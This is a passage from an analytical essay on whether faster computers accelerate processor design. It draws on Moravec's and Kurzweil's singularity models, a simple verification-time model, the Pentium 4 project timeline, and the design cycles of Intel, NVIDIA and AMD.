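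If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate without help from computers, *W* grows linearly with time and *V* = e<sup>*t*</sup>. This is ordinary exponential growth, like Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

If computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then d*W*/d*t* = *V*, and the solution is *V* = −1/*t*, where time counts up towards zero. Speed rises from 0.1 at *t* = −10 to 1 at *t* = −1 and 100 at *t* = −0.01, and becomes infinite at *t* = 0, a mathematical singularity. When people and computers both contribute, speed looks exponential for a long time but still becomes infinite at *t* = 0.

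Moravec thought that *V* = e<sup>*W*</sup> was "surely too optimistic", because a new idea often replaces an old one instead of multiplying its effect. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is a singularity again. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives the boundary between these cases. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*<sup>*p*</sup>, growth is exponential when *p* is exactly 1. When *p* is any higher, *x* becomes infinite after 1/(*p* − 1) units of time, which is 1 unit for *p* = 2 and 100 units for *p* = 1.01. The prediction of a singularity therefore depends on the value of *p*, which is very hard to measure.

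The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same argument with a weaker assumption. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that more powerful computers let people design still more powerful ones "more quickly", and gave computer-aided design software as an example. In a piece for the website Edge, he wrote that people designed the first computers with pencil and paper, while designers of modern ones set some high-level parameters and leave twelve levels of intermediate design to computers.

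In Kurzweil's equations, speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed. Computers that help design computers therefore produce steady exponential growth, which he calls a "regular Moore's Law". He gets acceleration only by adding that spending on computers also grows exponentially. (He prints the solution for this case as an exponential of *t*<sup>2</sup>, but the correct solution is a double exponential, which grows even faster.) He needed the acceleration to match his data, in which the speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966 and every year by 2001.

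Readers objected to Moravec's equations within the year. In an online discussion, Finney (1999, *Re: Hans Moravec*) expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Someone who replied to Finney complained more broadly that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

### Why Moore's law can't keep up with itself

Kevin Morris applied the idea of feedback to verification in a 2017 EEJournal article, *Expanding the Scope of Verification*. He argued that chips gradually outgrow the computers engineers use to check them, because a chip that is twice as complex doesn't do twice as much computing. "Moore's Law alone is not enough to keep up with Moore's Law," he wrote, and he compared the hope that it would be enough to a perpetual-motion machine, which runs down because it loses some energy on every turn.

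If each doubling of chip complexity doubles the work of checking a design but makes computers only 1.8 times as fast, checking takes 11 per cent longer with every generation. After ten generations, it takes nearly three times as long.

The comparison with perpetual motion is too pessimistic in one respect. A chipmaker can use its revenue to buy more computers, and its engineers can find better methods, whereas a perpetual-motion machine gets no energy from outside. Morris explains how a deficit could arise but gives no measurements to show how large it is. He also points out that engineers now have to check software, security and fault tolerance as well as logic, and that their brains have not doubled in capacity every two years. Faster computers do little to overcome the limits of human mental capacity.

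### A model of the computing time

A simple model can show when the deficit appears. The computing time for a design is

time = verification workload ÷ (speed of each machine × number of machines).

Suppose each generation of chips is *s* times as large as the last. The workload grows as size<sup>*a*</sup>, and the simulation speed of a machine built from the chips grows as size<sup>*b*</sup>. The company also buys *m* times as many machines for each generation. The computing time per design is then multiplied each generation by

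*s*<sup>*a*</sup> ÷ (*s*<sup>*b*</sup> × *m*) = *s*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup> ÷ *m*.

The exponent *a* measures how quickly the work of checking a chip grows with its size. Doubling the chip multiplies the simulation work by 2, 4 or 8 when *a* is 1, 2 or 3, which are the three rules in the earlier table of simulation work. The exponent *b* measures how much of a chip's growth turns into faster simulation. A machine built with a chip twice as large simulates twice as fast if *b* = 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if *b* = 0.5.

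The next table assumes that chips double in size each generation and that the first design needs 12 months of computing.

| *a* | *b* | Number of machines | Computing time is multiplied by | Time after five more generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | constant | 1 | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | constant | 2 | 32 years |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | doubles | 1 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | constant | 0.71 | 2 months |

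If *a* and *b* are equal, computing time stays the same, however fast chips improve. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, computing time doubles every generation unless the company doubles its number of machines. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, it falls to 0.71 of its previous length. Morris's deficit, with the figure of 1.8, corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.85.

The formula is the same whether a company designs a new chip on machines one generation older or three. Each extra generation of delay makes the machines slower by a factor of *s*<sup>*b*</sup>, so every design takes longer, but the ratio of one design time to the next doesn't change if the delay is constant.

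If a design needed only computing, the last row would lead to something like Moravec's singularity. The first design would take 12 months, the next 8.5, the next 6, and so on. The total would never exceed 41 months, so an infinite number of generations would appear within that time.

### Time that faster computers can't shorten

A design also takes time for manufacture and for human work such as planning, writing RTL and deciding how to fix a bug. We assume for now that this time, *H*, is the same for every generation and that none of it overlaps with the computing, so the design cycle is *H* plus the computing time. The table sets *H* at 36 months and again starts from 12 months of computing.

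| Generation | Cycle if computing time shrinks to 0.71 each time | Cycle if computing time doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48 months | 48 months |
| Second | 44 months | 60 months |
| Third | 42 months | 84 months |
| Sixth | 38 months | 420 months |

The shrinking cycle approaches 36 months but can't go below it, so even an infinitely fast computer would shorten the first cycle by only a quarter. But a workload that outgrows the computers can lengthen the cycle indefinitely. Chipmakers therefore have more to lose from a growing deficit than to gain from a growing surplus.

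A fixed *H* also removes the singularity. If each generation takes at least three years and is twice as fast as the last, speed doubles at most once every three years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Progress would accelerate beyond that only if each generation were a bigger improvement than the one before, or if the company cut *H*.

Adding computing time to the time spent on other work may exaggerate the benefit of faster computers, because engineers can do other work while simulations run. If the two run entirely in parallel, the design cycle lasts only as long as the longer one. A project with 36 months of other work and 12 months of parallel computing would not finish sooner with faster computers. The Pentium 4 project was in roughly this position, since verification stayed off the critical path.

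AI agents could shorten *H* by doing some of the engineers' work, which would make computer speed matter more, but the time in the factory would remain.

### Four years of the Pentium 4

Bentley's dates are enough to divide the Pentium 4 project into stages, but the stage lengths are approximate because he gives some dates only by season or quarter.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the first RTL work to joining up the first whole-chip model | late 1996 to spring 1997 | 6 months |
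| Until the RTL was largely complete | to mid-1998 | 15 months |
| Until tapeout | to December 1999 | 18 months |
| Until the first packaged chips arrived | to January 2000 | 1 month |
| Until Intel approved the chip for production | to October 2000 | 9 months |
| Until launch | to November 2000 | 1 month |

Much of the early work depended on people. Intel's engineers added features to the whole-chip model in stages over about a year. For each feature, one engineer took charge of running its tests and worked with the designers to fix it before anyone else used it. It took them more than six months to get a model that mostly worked and was worth testing hard.

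Faster simulation could have helped most in the 18 months from largely complete RTL to tapeout. If simulation alone had determined the length of that period, computers twice as fast would have saved nine months, or 19 per cent of the project's four years. That is an upper limit, since the engineers also spent those months fixing bugs and reworking circuits that were too slow.

More recently, Intel's IT department listed among its 2024 results a 19-week reduction in pre-silicon design cycles, which would be 9 per cent of a four-year project. Krishnapura and colleagues write that choosing the right type of server for each job makes product design and architecture validation 25 to 30 per cent faster. Neither figure separates the effect of newer processors from that of better software or organisation.

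### Testing on the first chips

The 11 months between the Pentium 4's tapeout and its launch made up nearly a quarter of the project. The factory needed only about a month to deliver the first packaged chips. Intel spent most of the remaining time testing them, and sent samples to customers in the first quarter of 2000 so they could begin work too.

In this stage a new chip finally helps to verify itself by running its own tests at full speed, hundreds of millions of times faster than Intel's Pentium III machines could simulate it. This feedback has no delay, but Intel still took another nine months to approve the chip for production, so running tests was evidently no longer the slow part. When a finished chip fails, engineers have to work out the cause even though they can see only a few internal signals. If the repair needs new masks, they must also wait for the factory.

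Some bugs are too rare for random tests to find, even on real chips. The Pentium 4 multiplication bug that Intel found by proof would have taken about 16,000 years to appear, on average, at a billion random multiplications a second.

Intel had over 10,000 of these proofs by tapeout, and when engineers reran them on the first variant of the Pentium 4, they found another complex bug in its arithmetic. One generation can therefore make the next easier to check by passing on knowledge, even if it is not a faster computer. Old tests don't always help as much: after finishing its own tests, the Pentium 4 team ran a suite inherited from earlier processors and found nothing important.

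### Waiting for new servers

A new processor doesn't speed up design work until a chipmaker installs it. Intel's *Efficiency through IT Hardware, Software & Process* gives four years as the usual interval for replacing its servers, though this varies with how Intel uses them. Intel chose the interval mainly on cost. New servers use less power and can save Intel from building another data centre, but Intel has to pay for them, and warranties and taxes also affect the best time to replace old ones.

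If a company replaces a quarter of its servers every year, the average server is two years old. Intel's capacity per server grew by about 13 per cent a year from 2009 to 2024. At that rate, servers with ages spread evenly from new to four years old have about 21 per cent less capacity than the same number of new ones. Intel's actual shortfall was probably smaller, because it kept adding servers, which gave it a larger share of new ones.

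Krishnapura and colleagues report two changes at Intel that shorten the wait. Intel says it can upgrade servers sooner by replacing only the processor and memory, because each upgrade costs less. By 2025, it had installed more than 395,000 servers that allow this. It also cut the time between a server's delivery and its first use from over ten days to one, though that saving is small compared with a design cycle of several years.

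It can take about eight years to get from the start of one chip's design to the sale of a chip designed entirely on computers that use it. Intel began the Pentium 4's RTL in late 1996 and started using Pentium 4 machines for simulation around 2001. A new design started on those machines would go on sale around 2005 if it also took four years. Designs already under way in 2001 could benefit sooner, but only in their later stages.

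### How much can Vera help Rosa?

A chipmaker may have little time to use a processor in designing its immediate successor, as NVIDIA's plans show. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia Deep Dives Vera CPU for AI Data Centers*, Vera was due to become generally available in the second half of 2026. NVIDIA was already using it to design Rosa in July, 18 to 29 months before the 2028 launch that Burt gives for Rosa.

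Part of that time comes after tapeout. If Rosa needs 11 months from tapeout to launch, as the Pentium 4 did, its engineers can use Vera for only the last 7 to 18 months of work before tapeout. If Rosa takes four years from the first RTL, they started in 2024, on older machines.

Suppose 12 months of computing remained in July 2026, and the tapeout had to wait for all of it. Vera's speedup of up to 1.5 times on selected jobs would save at most four months. Designing a processor on Vera from the start could save more time, but that processor would probably go on sale around 2030 or later.

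Because of the long delay, designers also have to guess what people will want from a computer years later. AMD has criticised NVIDIA for presenting Vera as a processor made for AI agents. *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* (Roach, 2026) reports that NVIDIA replied that it had relied on basic principles and "product intuition" when designing Vera. If NVIDIA can't foresee its customers' needs that far ahead, it probably can't foresee exactly what its own verification engineers will need either.

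### Yearly products from designs that take years

Chip companies release new products much more often than every four years because their projects overlap. If each design takes four years regardless of how many teams the company has, one team can finish a product every four years, two teams can finish one every two years, and four teams can finish one every year.

Cutress (2019) reports in *An Interview with AMD’s CTO Mark Papermaster* that AMD releases a new processor core every 12 to 18 months and has a "constantly leapfrogging set of design teams". When one team finishes, it moves on to a later project. If an idea isn't ready in time for one design, the next team can use it.

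The separate designs took much longer than 18 months. TechRadar's *AMD is already working on advanced Zen 5 processors* reports that work on Zen 5 had begun by the first anniversary of the original Zen chips, in early 2018. AMD unveiled Zen 5 in 2024, having introduced five generations of Zen in seven years, according to Tom's Hardware's *An interview with AMD's Mike Clark, the Father of Zen*. AMD released a new generation every year or two, but Zen 5 took six years from early work to launch.

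Only a few people may have worked on Zen 5 at first, with a full team joining later. In 2019, two separate teams were designing Zen 4 and Zen 5 at the same time, according to TechRadar's *AMD's future plans for crushing Intel and taking over the world*. If two teams take turns to finish a core every 12 to 18 months, each finishes one every two to three years, which fits with this staffing pattern. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, says in AnandTech's *Making AMD Tick* that engineers work at least three to four years ahead.

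Overlapping projects help verification somewhat, because engineers can move to better machines during a project. The newest processor available is two years old on average if a company releases one every four years, and six months old if it releases one every year. But a chip released after one year of progress is usually a smaller improvement than one released after four. Four yearly gains of 30 per cent multiply to about 2.9, the same as a single 2.9-fold gain after four years. Releasing chips more often doesn't make progress faster unless the extra teams also produce more improvements.

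The extra teams also need their own computing capacity. A company with four designs in progress has to simulate all four, so it spreads the added capacity of a faster processor over more work.

### What a constant delay costs

Suppose computing capacity grows by 30 per cent a year, as Intel's design capacity did, and designers always work with the capacity that was available four years earlier. Without the delay, they would have 1.3<sup>4</sup>, or 2.9, times as much. In the table, the newest computers have a capacity of 100 in the first year.

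| Year | Newest computers | Computers four years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 |
| 4 | 286 | 100 |
| 8 | 816 | 286 |

Both columns grow 2.9-fold every four years. A constant delay lowers the amount of computing that designers have but not its growth rate. When they run many separate tests, designers can make up for the delay by using 2.9 times as many machines. The speed of a single long simulation depends mostly on the speed of each core, which has improved more slowly. In 2019 Papermaster put the industry's gain at about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, a four-year delay leaves designers with cores that are only 1.3 times slower.

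Shortening the delay gives designers a one-time gain in computing. If the delay falls from four years to three, they gain an extra 30 per cent, and then growth continues at the old rate. Progress can seem to accelerate during the change.

This calculation assumes that something other than the designers' computers sets the growth rate, such as factory technology, human ideas or spending. If computers themselves drive progress, as Kurzweil assumes, a delay does slow growth. Suppose computing would grow by 30 per cent a year if designers always had the newest machines. Using machines four years behind slows growth, but slower growth also narrows the gap between the old machines and the newest ones. The rate settles at about 16 per cent a year, with the old machines 1.8 times slower than the newest.

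(In continuous terms, 30 per cent a year is a rate of 0.262. With a delay of four years, the new rate *r* must satisfy *r* = 0.262 × e<sup>−4*r*</sup>, which gives 0.146.)

A delay also prevents Moravec's singularity, in which computer speed becomes infinite. If this year's progress depends on the computers of four years ago, and those had a finite speed, this year's progress is finite too. Speed could still grow faster than exponentially under his most optimistic assumption.

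In practice, chip progress has depended heavily on factories, people and money as well as on designers' computers. So the effect of the delay probably lies between the two cases, with somewhat slower growth and less computing power at any given time.

### Did faster computers make progress accelerate?

There is good evidence that chipmakers needed faster computers, but that is a different claim from saying that faster computers made progress accelerate. Intel, for example, would have needed five to ten times as many of its oldest IBM machines to match the Pentium IIIs that simulated the Pentium 4. Without better computers, companies would have had to spend far more, test less or make simpler chips.

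Progress can depend on faster computers in this way without speeding up. When *a* = *b* in the model, each generation of chips is needed to check the next, but every design takes as long as the last. If the company stopped upgrading its computers, its design cycle would start getting longer.

Acceleration would mean that design cycles were getting shorter or that each generation was a larger step than the one before. AMD's experience doesn't suggest either. Cutress asked Papermaster whether the company's recent success might let it release products more often, and he answered that 12 to 18 months was "the right rate for us". NVIDIA still says engineers spend years on validation before manufacture. Faster computers may have kept these cycles from growing without shortening them.

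Moore's law can't settle the matter either, because steady doubling fits both Moravec's model without any help from computers and Kurzweil's model in which computers do all the work. To tell the models apart, we would need to know how long the same designs would have taken on older machines, and companies have little reason to run that experiment.
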